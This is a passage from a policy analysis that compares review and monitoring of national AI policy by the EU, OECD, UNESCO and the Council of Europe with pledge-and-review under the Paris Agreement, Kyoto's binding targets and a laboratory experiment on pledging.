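The Commission has done more about monitoring. It paid the OECD for the 2025 progress report, which revived the country-by-country comparison that had stopped in 2023. All 27 governments answered the survey, 23 took part in interviews, and OECD staff presented the results to national officials in June 2025. A second volume covers the use of AI in particular sectors. The auditors had asked for regular monitoring, however, and most of the first volume's information ends in December 2024. The Commission has since announced a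 European AI Observatory to track developments continuously, as part of the Apply AI Strategy launched in October 2025.

The OECD found that 24 of the 27 EU countries had AI strategies by the end of 2024, but only 12 had dedicated budgets for them. Fewer than half used well-defined indicators to track their progress, and relatively few published their evaluations. The OECD concluded that common EU indicators, which the Commission and governments had agreed to develop in 2019, would make it easier to compare countries.

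### A failed method or an unfinished one

There is a lot of evidence that nobody really tried the open method, which could explain this record even if the method works for AI. The plan lacked national targets, common indicators and regular reviews, and ministers had little part in it after its launch. The auditors point out that the EU has a framework linking national measures to its climate objectives, and that nothing in the open method would have prevented a similar one for AI.

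Some politicians also wanted a stronger process. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called the plan "hardly enough" in his *Position Paper on the 2021 'Coordinated Plan on AI'* (2022) and proposed a political process like the Lisbon agenda to pull all the member states along. According to the auditors, the plan already used the method that came out of Lisbon, so Voss presumably wanted more political weight behind it.

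The poor execution was partly a result of the plan being voluntary. The Commission could drop the annual reviews because nothing obliged it to hold them, and governments that were behind had no reason to insist on them. The auditors had found similar neglect in the European Semester. If those in charge of a voluntary process often let it lapse, the method is at fault as well as the people running it.

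The national strategies are the part of the plan that governments did carry out, and they allow a limited test of its influence. In the OECD's survey, 21 governments said they had considered the Coordinated Plan in at least some parts of their strategies. The European Court of Auditors goes further and calls the EU plans instrumental in triggering national strategies. That may be right for some latecomers, but the US had already adopted an AI research plan in 2016 and China a development plan in 2017, so governments plainly had other reasons to write such documents.

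The contents of the strategies are even weaker evidence. The OECD found that domestic agendas largely determined what the strategies contained and that there was little structured cooperation across borders. The main exceptions were cloud computing, supercomputing and health projects such as a shared collection of genomes, where governments had something concrete to build together. About half of the governments reported that generative AI had influenced recent updates to their strategies. National officials told the OECD that they valued the plan's general goals but wanted more practical guidance on how to reach them.

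The plan probably led some governments to produce their strategies sooner and gave officials a common list of topics. There is little sign that it changed how much governments spent or what they did with the money. We also can't learn much about peer review from it, because no government had to explain its strategy to the others.

### The same governments under binding duties

EU governments have also had AI-related duties that they could not decline. Under the Digital Decade programme, which the EU adopted in 2022, every government must write a national roadmap towards the EU's digital targets for 2030. The European Court of Auditors describes one of these targets as 75 per cent of companies using AI, up from 8 per cent in 2021. According to the OECD, the target also covers cloud computing and data analytics, which makes it considerably easier to reach.

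The programme has given some governments a common way to measure AI progress, which the Coordinated Plan never did. Croatia still had no AI strategy at the end of 2024, but it was tracking AI-related progress through its digital strategy and its Digital Decade roadmap. Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, among others, track AI with indicators linked to the programme. Requiring governments to write a plan therefore seems to produce somewhat more consistent reporting than asking them to. It is less clear whether the requirement changes policy. In 2024 the auditors said only that the roadmaps might help clarify national targets for AI investment and uptake. They recommended using the programme's tools to agree on national investment targets, but the Commission rejected this recommendation.

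The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, is a much stronger form of law. Most of its rules are for companies, but it also gave governments until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce them. Many missed that deadline, according to the head of the TIC Council, quoted in Euronews (2025). The TIC Council represents the companies that check whether AI products comply with the Act. Governments cannot formally approve those companies until the national authorities are in place, so the delay held up the checks. The TIC Council's members have a commercial interest in the checks beginning, but the European Commission described the same problem when it proposed to change the Act. The Commission also blamed a lack of the technical standards and guidance that companies needed to comply.

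The EU then postponed the rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or assist the police. These had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament voted for the change on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

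Governments also got more time for one of their own duties. Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that they now have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for testing new AI systems. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

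Governments were still late under binding law, but the delay was harder to overlook. The Commission had to give reasons for postponing the rules, Parliament and the Council had to vote, and companies now have fixed new dates to prepare for. The annual reviews of the Coordinated Plan lapsed without any of this, and only an audit years later drew attention to the lapse.

Much of the Act also went ahead. Legal 500 notes that the Act's first bans, on practices such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose AI models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. These duties apply more directly to frontier AI than anything in the Coordinated Plan, and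 the Commission can impose the fines without waiting for 27 governments to set up their authorities. The high-risk rules depended much more on those authorities, but they also depended on the missing standards, which might have delayed the rules even if every government had been on time.

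## Reviews of national AI policy by the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe

Three organisations with a wider membership than the EU also follow national AI policy. The OECD surveys governments twice a year. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, helps them assess how ready they are for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written a binding AI convention that requires the countries that join it to report. The OECD and UNESCO have collected a lot of information, but there is little sign that governments question one another about it, and very little of it concerns frontier AI.

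### The OECD's survey and database

OECD members adopted a Recommendation on AI, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, in May 2019 and revised it in 2023 and 2024. Five of its ten principles describe trustworthy AI, including qualities such as transparency and security. The other five are recommendations to governments, such as funding research and preparing workers for change. By December 2023, all 38 OECD members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had signed up. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) that the Recommendation is a political commitment to make an effort and has no legal force.

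The OECD checks on the principles mainly through a survey. Twice a year it invites an official in each participating government, the national contact point, to report new AI policies in a set format, with fields such as description, budget and target group. The answers go into a public database. In a report for a meeting of ministers, the OECD (2024) counted 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in January 2024. Of these, 850 came from the EU and the 46 countries that had signed up to the principles, an average of about 18 each.

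By 2026 the database covered more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. OECD analysts edit what governments send in. For example, a contact point added the OECD entry on UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 11 May 2026, and an analyst updated it six days later. An analyst can presumably correct or complete a description this way, but that is much weaker scrutiny than asking a government why a policy is late or whether it works.

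National officials responsible for AI policy also meet in a working party that oversees the OECD's work on AI. According to the OECD, they exchange experience there and look at how governments design, carry out and evaluate their policies. The OECD's aid reviews include examiners, a session in which one country answers for its record, and recommendations to that country's government. The OECD's description of the working party mentions none of these. Officials may well ask each other hard questions informally, but in the regular procedure the secretariat compiles what governments send in and a committee of governments approves the resulting report.

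The committee approved reports of this kind in 2021 and 2023. The 2024 report to ministers was the five-year review that the OECD's governing council ordered when it adopted the principles. Its conclusions are gentle. The OECD treats the number of initiatives as a sign of governments' commitment, although a government can list policies it would have adopted anyway, and the total grows whenever another country joins the survey. Where the OECD finds a gap, as in monitoring AI's effects on jobs, it doesn't name the governments that are behind, so a trade union or an opposition politician would have little to use to press their own government.

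The OECD's principles seem to have had more influence than the monitoring. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use the OECD's definition of an AI system, updated in November 2023. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies draw on the principles. Their answers are weak evidence, because they were reporting on themselves to the organisation that wrote the principles. The shared definition is much better evidence, because anyone can compare the texts. But lawmakers didn't need a review to adopt the definition; they used it because they found it useful.

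The monitoring contributed to one identifiable change, a revision of the principles. In the 2024 report, the OECD proposed additions on disinformation, misuse and dealing with harmful or unwanted behaviour by AI systems, and it revised the principles later that year.

In answers to a questionnaire that the OECD sent out in December 2023, some governments recommended a way to monitor and report on progress, with benchmarks and case studies. Another suggestion was that the OECD review countries' existing policies and offer expert advice. The main difficulty governments reported was that the principles were too general to turn into practical measures. This also makes review difficult, because it is hard to show that a government has failed to live up to a principle such as "human-centred values and fairness".

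In spring 2024 the OECD was preparing separate reviews of Germany and Egypt, the closest it had come to meeting these requests. In comments to a UN advisory body, the OECD (2024) described the reviews as a way to help countries develop AI policy. With only two countries in five years, the OECD has no regular cycle in which every government knows it will be reviewed. It can clearly do more when someone requests and pays for the work, as the European Commission did for the 2025 report on the EU's Coordinated Plan.

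An index of countries may add some pressure on governments. The OECD (2026) plans to publish an interactive version towards the end of 2026, with comparable indicators of AI research, investment, innovation, talent, adoption and policy. If the index embarrasses governments into acting, most will probably try to produce and use more AI, because most of the indicators measure that.

### UNESCO's reports and readiness assessments

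UNESCO's member states, then 193, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. Its policy areas include the environment, gender, culture, education, work and health. UNESCO's earlier *Toward a draft text of a recommendation on the ethics* explained that governments are invited to report on a recommendation, generally every four years, but do not ratify it. On that schedule, the first reports on the AI recommendation would come around 2025.

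UNESCO has used such reports for several older agreements on culture. Its own evaluators examined how well they work in *Evaluation of UNESCO's Periodic Reporting on the Culture Sector's Conventions and Recommendations* (Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders, 2024), using interviews with staff and outside experts and survey answers from 110 countries. On average, 56 people in a country contributed to its reporting, but the quality of the data was mixed. Too few governments replied to show regional or global patterns. Those that did were reporting on themselves, often without sources, and many questions allowed only a yes or no answer. UNESCO's governing bodies put the reports on their agendas but spent little time on them. Fewer than a quarter of the countries' respondents used any of the online platforms that publish the results.

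The culture reports were of some use to UNESCO, which drew on them for regional action plans under two of the conventions. Reporting rates had also risen for nearly all the agreements. Reports on AI may get more attention, because more politicians care about AI than about subjects such as the status of artists. But governments would still be describing their own record, and there is no sign that anyone would have more time to question them.

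UNESCO's most visible follow-up on AI is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a diagnosis it carries out with the country. UNESCO developed it after member states asked for help identifying where they stood, and launched it in December 2022. Indice Latam, a Latin American AI index, describes the steps. The country forms a national team and hires local consultants. Public officials fill in a questionnaire on five areas: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technology and infrastructure. Workshops add information from companies and civil society, and the team then publishes a report with policy recommendations.

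A country that goes through this assessment largely examines itself, with outside help. In the Netherlands, the research group TNO Vector carried out the assessment for two ministries and announced the result under the title *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI*. The Netherlands may deserve the good score, but a group working for ministries is less free to criticise the government than the EU's auditors were when they examined the Coordinated Plan.

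Countries have some contact with each other. TNO Vector reports that other governments approached it through UNESCO to ask how to use the method, though they were learning more about how to run an assessment than about what policy to adopt. UNESCO (2025) also mentions a "global peer review" at its 2025 forum on AI ethics, but does not explain who reviewed whom or what resulted.

The number of countries taking part in UNESCO's assessments has grown quickly. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a UNESCO figure of nearly 60, and by November 2025 UNESCO was reporting more than 70. The later figure includes assessments still in progress, so fewer reports are finished. Much of the money comes from the Japanese government, the European Commission and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity. This funding makes assessments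 possible in countries that could not easily pay for them, but a second assessment, which would show whether anything had improved, may depend on a donor's interest.

### Chile's assessment and what came of it

Chile was one of the first countries to use the method. UNESCO worked with the government and a consultancy for about a year and consulted more than 300 AI experts, civil society representatives and others. The consultancy, Foresight Consulting (2024), describes three stages: a diagnosis of the state of AI in Chile, a roadmap drawn up with people from inside and outside government, and recommendations for a national strategy.

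UNESCO found that Chile's ministries were not coordinating clearly on the quality and management of data, which made it hard for public bodies to share information quickly and securely. It blamed this for the lack of any policy on AI and the environment, large gaps in knowledge about governing technology in the public sector, and a shortage of information about how technology affects children, women and sexual minorities. A minister could act on this finding, unlike a count of initiatives.

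It is much less clear whether the assessment's recommendations led to any law, budget or institution. Chile already had a national AI policy, which the assessment was partly meant to help update, so the government was apparently already planning to revise it. The science ministry also helped gather information for the assessment, and some of the recommendations may have repeated what its officials already intended. A revised policy that matched the recommendations would therefore be weak evidence that the assessment had influenced it.

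El Salvador's national AI agency cannot be credited to UNESCO's report on the country because, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, UNESCO produced the report in cooperation with that agency.

Ghana and Cambodia are probably better places to look for an effect over the next few years. *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports that people expect the results to help develop Ghana's national strategy. The OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), an entry in the policy database, says that a 2025 assessment found that Cambodia had no finalised AI strategy and that its institutions were fragmented. Because there is now a dated record of these gaps, it will be reasonable to give the assessment some of the credit if Cambodia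 adopts a strategy that fills them in roughly the terms of the report, though the country was also taking part in talks on AI governance with its neighbours in South-East Asia.

Any success the assessments have is more likely to come from teaching officials something or, as in Ireland, from giving a reform-minded ministry an argument to use against other ministries. Embarrassment is an unlikely explanation, because a government that has helped produce a report and chosen the occasion for its release has little to fear from it. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes how India's technology ministry launched the country's report jointly with UNESCO at an AI summit in New Delhi.

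### A binding duty to report that has not yet begun

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and unlike the OECD and UNESCO texts, it is a treaty. Each party must submit a report within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the convention. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives, which will decide their format and how to handle them. The convention leaves open whether governments will question one another about the reports.

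No government owes a report yet, because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan but not China. Albania had signed most recently, in June. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are.

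The obligations in the Council of Europe's AI convention apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, the convention text requires each government to declare in writing, when it signs or ratifies, whether it will apply the same obligations or take other appropriate measures. Norway chose to apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures. This choice matters a great deal for frontier AI, which is mostly developed by private companies.

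The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, which it had adopted almost two years earlier, so the declaration describes an existing policy. The declaration contains no dates, and it did not stop the EU from postponing the Act's high-risk rules soon afterwards.

The voluntary processes have moved much faster. The OECD had produced two reports on its principles within about four years of adopting them, while the convention still has no parties more than two years after opening for signature. Once the convention is in force, a government that stops reporting will be breaking a treaty, whereas the annual reviews of the Coordinated Plan could simply lapse. The binding duty should therefore keep reports coming, but it will not make them frank. A government could meet it with the kind of unsourced description of its own record that UNESCO's evaluators found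 in the culture reports.

### How little of this concerns frontier AI

One of the OECD's ten principles covers the robustness, security and safety of all kinds of AI. The fields that the OECD describes for its regular survey, such as a description, a budget and a target group, could be filled in for a new AI safety institute or for a subsidy for farm robots. A government can therefore report its work on frontier AI if it wants to. But these fields would not show whether it tests the most capable models before their release, or what it would do if a test went badly.

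The OECD asked about advanced AI more directly in its December 2023 questionnaire, using questions it had first asked the G7. Seventeen respondents picked the main opportunities from a list, but only seven picked the main risks. Disinformation and threats to cybersecurity were chosen most often, and most respondents also chose bias and risks to safety. Seven answers are far too few to show what 46 governments think, and they give opinions about risk rather than evidence of action to address it.

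The answers suggest that some officials want the subject to get more attention. Respondents widely regarded the governance of advanced AI as the most important and urgent policy priority. One government told the OECD that more work might be needed to find out how well the principles work, particularly against the risks of frontier systems.

UNESCO's questionnaire is further from the subject, since none of its five areas is specifically about frontier AI, though a government could presumably mention the topic under law. The findings UNESCO highlights illustrate what the assessments measure. In Kenya, 17 per cent of people in rural areas have internet access, compared with 44 per cent in towns. In South Africa, 15 per cent of people have basic digital skills, compared with a world average of about 44 per cent. Indonesia spends 0.2 per cent of its GDP on research and development. In Senegal,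 farming and environmental models trained on data from French-speaking cities worked badly in the countryside and in local languages.

These findings matter for whether AI benefits people in those countries and is fair to them. They have almost no bearing on whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control, which UNESCO did not design the assessments to examine. According to figures ITU cites, most of the countries are in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, where governments have little power over the companies that build such models. Some of the reforms might still help with safety indirectly, because a country whose ministries cannot share data would also struggle to respond to a serious AI incident.

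It is harder to tell how much the Council of Europe's reports will cover, because nobody has written one yet. Harm from a frontier model could fall within the convention if it affected people's rights. But the convention excludes national defence, as well as research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Some of the main worries about frontier AI concern unreleased models that companies are still developing. Whether the reports cover these models will depend largely on how broadly governments read the exception for testing. Governments may have to explain their reading for the first time in the first reports.

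In December 2023, G7 leaders endorsed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima Process. The code's reporting framework, as updated in May 2026, collects reports from companies, not governments. A company can use it to describe how it tests its models, but the company's home government does not have to tell other governments whether it has checked that description.

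## National climate contributions under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is already in force, unlike the Council of Europe's AI convention. It requires nearly every government to write a national climate plan and report on it, but not to meet the plan's targets. This makes it the largest trial so far of review without binding targets. It is also easier to judge than the employment and AI cases, because researchers can estimate whether greenhouse gas emissions rose or fell.

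### What the treaty requires

Each government's national plan under the Paris Agreement, called a nationally determined contribution, states how far it will cut or limit its emissions and by what year. Article 4 of the *Paris Agreement* provides that each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive contributions "that it intends to achieve". This wording creates a legal duty to have a contribution, but not to achieve it. Governments must also take domestic measures aimed at achieving it. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that this requires a serious effort, so a government that did nothing would break the treaty, but one that made a serious effort and fell short would not.

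Negotiators took these verbs seriously. On the last day of the Paris conference, the American delegation noticed "shall" where it expected "should" in a sentence about developed countries' targets. Binding targets would probably have needed the consent of the US Senate, which President Obama had no prospect of getting. The organisers changed the word to "should" as a technical correction, and the conference adopted the agreement that evening.

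Governments submit a new contribution every five years. Each is supposed to go beyond the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but the government itself decides what is possible. A compliance committee can take up a case when a government fails to file a contribution or a report. The committee cannot punish governments or object to what a contribution contains, so the treaty sets up something close to process-only review.

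### Pledge and review before Paris

The idea predates any binding climate target. In 1991, while governments were negotiating the UN climate convention, Japan proposed that each country pledge its own measures and let an international team review them. Britain and France were sympathetic, but environmental groups mocked the idea as "hedge and retreat". The negotiators dropped it but kept a duty to file national reports.

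The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, but none for developing countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

Governments met in Copenhagen in 2009 but failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Instead, they invited countries to submit their own targets, which revived the pledging half of Japan's proposal. Together, these targets fell far short of what was needed to limit warming to 2°C, and the negotiators of the Paris Agreement later added a regular cycle of new pledges and stronger review. Governments chose pledges and review because too few would accept binding rules.

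### Reports, experts and questions

Governments adopted common reporting rules in 2018. According to C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), the rules standardise what all countries report but give developing countries some flexibility, and governments must review them by 2028. Governments must report their emissions and progress towards their contributions every two years. The first reports were due at the end of 2024, and by late October 2026, 137 of roughly 195 parties had filed one, covering about 85 per cent of global emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, so some governments will owe two. The poorest countries and small island states, however, may file when they choose.

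A team of technical experts, nominated by governments but serving in a personal capacity, then examines each report. They check whether it follows the rules and identify where the government could improve it. They can point out, for example, that a government's figures leave out a source of methane, but the rules forbid them to make political judgments or to assess whether a contribution or a domestic policy is adequate.

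During the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress" (FMCP), other governments can ask about anything the experts leave out. C2ES (2025) describes this stage as an open dialogue about successes and difficulties, in which governments exchange written questions and answers and then meet in person, over about four months. The first meeting, in June 2025, covered three countries in two hours, according to UNFCCC's *Reflection session on FMCP* (2025). That is an average of 40 minutes each, including the country's own presentation. Fifteen parties asked questions, including China, India and Saudi Arabia (UNFCCC, 2025).

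A year later, many more countries were under review, but few governments sent written questions. The UNFCCC counted 182 written questions to 37 parties before the June 2026 session, or about five each. All of them came from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Other governments could still speak at the meeting or read the published answers, and many poorer ones probably lack the staff to study 37 reports. Still, the lack of questions from most governments matters if the process is supposed to change policy by embarrassing countries in front of their peers. The process also produces no recommendations like those OECD examiners make to donor countries.

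Every five years, governments also carry out a global stocktake of their collective progress. The first ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call for all countries to move away from fossil fuels, without singling any out. WAM reports that 90 per cent of the parties with new contributions said the stocktake had informed those contributions. This is weaker evidence of the stocktake's influence than it seems, because under the rules every government is supposed to explain how the stocktake informed its contribution. The next stocktake is due in 2028, and National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* warns that the latest assessment by the UN's scientific panel may not be ready in time.

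The weakness of consensus, already a concern in the OECD's reviews, was plain at the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the conference, would have asked governments to revisit and strengthen their contributions before the 2028 stocktake, but governments never adopted the final decision. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a small group of parties blocked wording on fossil fuels, and a larger group refused a text without it.

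### Late pledges and small cuts

Contributions for 2035 were due on 10 February 2025, and only about a dozen parties met the deadline. The Center for American Progress's *Nationally Determined Contributions* (2025) reports that 36 countries had submitted one by 22 September. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had done so. Most governments therefore file a plan eventually, even though nobody can penalise them for being late.

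The plans have had little effect on expected warming. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes yearly estimates of warming by 2100, both if governments fulfil their contributions and if they continue current policies. The figures below come from UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025) and Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

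| UNEP's report | Contributions fulfilled | Current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

In the 2025 report, the contributions column appears to improve by about 0.3°C. But changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of this, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal from the agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, explains in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) that the 2026 figure is worse because the United States had left by then and researchers had revised past emissions upwards. According to RTTNews' *Global Warming Will Breach 1.5°C, Requiring Deep, Fast Cuts, UN Reports* (2026), the contributions that arrived between the two reports hardly made a difference.

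The difference between the two columns, the gap between promises and enacted policy, has shrunk to 0.2°C. The Mail & Guardian reports that the main reason is that UNEP removed the American pledge and used current American policies in its place. Apart from that change, governments have made little progress in bringing their policies into line with their pledges.

Some governments are on course to meet their contributions, but the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) notes that they have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would deliver anyway. As of November 2025, no G20 member had used the new round of contributions to strengthen its 2030 target, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025).

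Together, the new contributions would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035 if governments carried them out in full. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares this with the 45 per cent cut in the most ambitious scenario UNEP still considers possible, in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C. Even UNEP's scenario for staying below 2°C requires a 24 per cent cut.

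### The agreement or cheaper clean energy

The case for Paris rests mostly on the longer trend. Global emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, but by only 0.8 per cent a year after that. Projected warming has also fallen since 2015, though by how much depends on the starting point. UN News puts the projection at the time of the agreement at 3 to 3.5°C, the Center for American Progress puts it at 3.1 to 5.2°C, and the drafters in Antalya cited "more than 4 °C according to some projections". The projection is now 2.6°C, so the improvement could be less than half a degree or more than two degrees. UNEP believes that the agreement played a key role in this improvement, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

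Cheaper clean energy explains at least part of the same trend. Since 2015, clean power capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters expected, and solar power seven times as fast, as costs fell, according to GeekWeek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026). Projections in 2015 of 3.5°C or more of warming were based on much less solar power than the world went on to build, so they would have come down even if no government had changed its contribution. Solar panels were also getting cheaper long before the Paris Agreement, because of German subsidies from 2000 onwards and then mass production in China.

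The effects of policy and price are hard to separate, since subsidies created the early market in which solar panels became cheap, and the agreement may have led investors to expect lasting demand. UNEP's executive summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), refers to evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. It also shows that 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade, by 1.8 billion tonnes in total, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. But the effects of climate policies are not necessarily due to the Paris Agreement, since some of the policies predate it, such as the EU's carbon market (2005) and Britain's Climate Change Act (2008).

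Germany offers better evidence. In March 2021 its Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law did not adequately set out emission cuts after 2030. Parliament had written the Paris temperature goal into that law, and the judges used the goal in their reasoning. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55 to a 65 per cent cut below 1990 levels and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. Young climate activists and judges made use of an international text, much as Belgian ministers used EU pension figures. Nobody had to question the German government at a UN meeting for this to happen, and such questioning under the Paris Agreement did not begin until four years later.

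The agreement probably contributed something, mainly by giving courts, campaigners and ministries an agreed goal to cite. Policies that changed because of the expert reviews or other governments' questions are much harder to find, though the reviews and questions have barely had time to change any.

### Pledge and review in the laboratory

An experiment can include a control group, which the Paris Agreement does not have. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had 195 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game for money in groups of five. The instructions did not mention climate change.

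Each player had five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool, whatever its colour, paid €0.05 to each of the five players. A large enough pool also protected them from a disaster in which everyone would lose €20. The disaster was certain with 50 chips or fewer in the pool, and each chip above 50 reduced the risk by two percentage points, to zero at 100. A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without contributing the more valuable red ones.

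Once the pool held more than 50 chips, giving up another red one cost a player €1 and returned €0.45: €0.05 directly and €0.40 from the lower risk of losing €20. A selfish player would therefore keep the chip, even though giving it would earn the group as a whole €2.25. If everyone gave everything, each player went home with €24, including a separate fund of €19 that could not go into the pool, compared with €14.50 if everyone gave nothing.

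The players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. They then pledged individual amounts, and finally contributed in two stages. Targets and pledges were not binding, and everyone could see everyone else's choices. In every condition except the control, the players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw each player's average grade. The grades did not affect anyone's payment. Players gave them after the pledges in one condition, between the two contribution stages in another, and after all the contributions in the third.

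Review clearly affected what the players said they would do. Grading either before or after the contributions raised the proposed group target by about 13 chips, from a base of about 79. Higher targets led to higher pledges. In every condition, though, the average group pledged less than its target and contributed less than it had pledged.

The effect on contributions was much smaller. Grading before or between the contribution stages made no statistically significant difference. When grading came at the end, contributions were 19 per cent higher than in the control condition, and the average risk of disaster fell from 84 to 62 per cent. But a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in nine (P = .112). With only 39 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. If the late grades did help, it must have been because players expected them, since the grades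 arrived too late for anyone to contribute more in response.

When players graded one another before contributing, those who had made large pledges got better grades. After the contributions, large pledges led to worse grades, because the players who made them often contributed less than they had pledged. This is a reason for a real review to question governments about what they have done, since they can win praise for an ambitious plan before carrying it out. Questioning under the Paris Agreement does at least cover progress as well as plans.

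A few uncooperative players could also ruin a group's results. Barrett and Dannenberg defined a free rider as anyone who contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage. The 11 most successful groups had one free rider in total, while the six that collected 50 chips or fewer averaged 1.66 per group. Other players responded to free riders by contributing less themselves, and a bad grade did little to prevent this.

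Five students who see every contribution are a poor model of 195 governments. The game has no courts, parliaments or rival ministries, so it cannot show how people use outside commitments in domestic politics, which seems to have mattered in Ireland, Belgium and Germany. It may therefore understate what review can do. But Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real cooperation is harder in other ways. For instance, cuts in one country can push polluting industries into another. They would keep pledge and review but add agreements on particular gases and industries, with incentives to take part. One of their examples was a planned amendment to the Montreal Protocol to limit HFCs, a group of refrigerants. Governments adopted it a few months later.

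### What Kyoto's binding targets achieved

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that took part fully had met their targets, although nine had emitted more than their limits and made up the difference with credits from elsewhere. Together the countries beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Most of that surplus was "hot air", meaning allowances that former communist countries did not need because their industries had collapsed in the 1990s.

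Researchers disagree about whether the Kyoto Protocol's targets reduced emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, estimated that the protocol cut emissions within the countries that had targets by about 7 per cent, but did not cut the emissions from what those countries consumed, because they imported more carbon-intensive goods. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, also estimated a cut of about 7 per cent, compared with a scenario without the protocol. Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, used a similar method on individual countries and found no evidence of an effect among the major emitters.

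Kyoto's binding targets may have achieved a moderate cut in emissions in a limited group of countries, and possibly much less once emissions from imported goods are counted. Nobody can give a comparable figure for Paris. Researchers could compare Kyoto countries with countries that had no targets, but nearly every country joined Paris. Such broad participation is a strength of the agreement's design, but it makes the agreement's effect much harder to evaluate. The EU's employment strategy also lacked a comparison group.

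Countries have left both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. In 2011, when its emissions were far above its target, Canada announced that it would withdraw from Kyoto. If it had stayed, it would have had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 per cent penalty. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused new targets after 2012. The United States left Paris in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, although it faced no penalty for missing its contribution.

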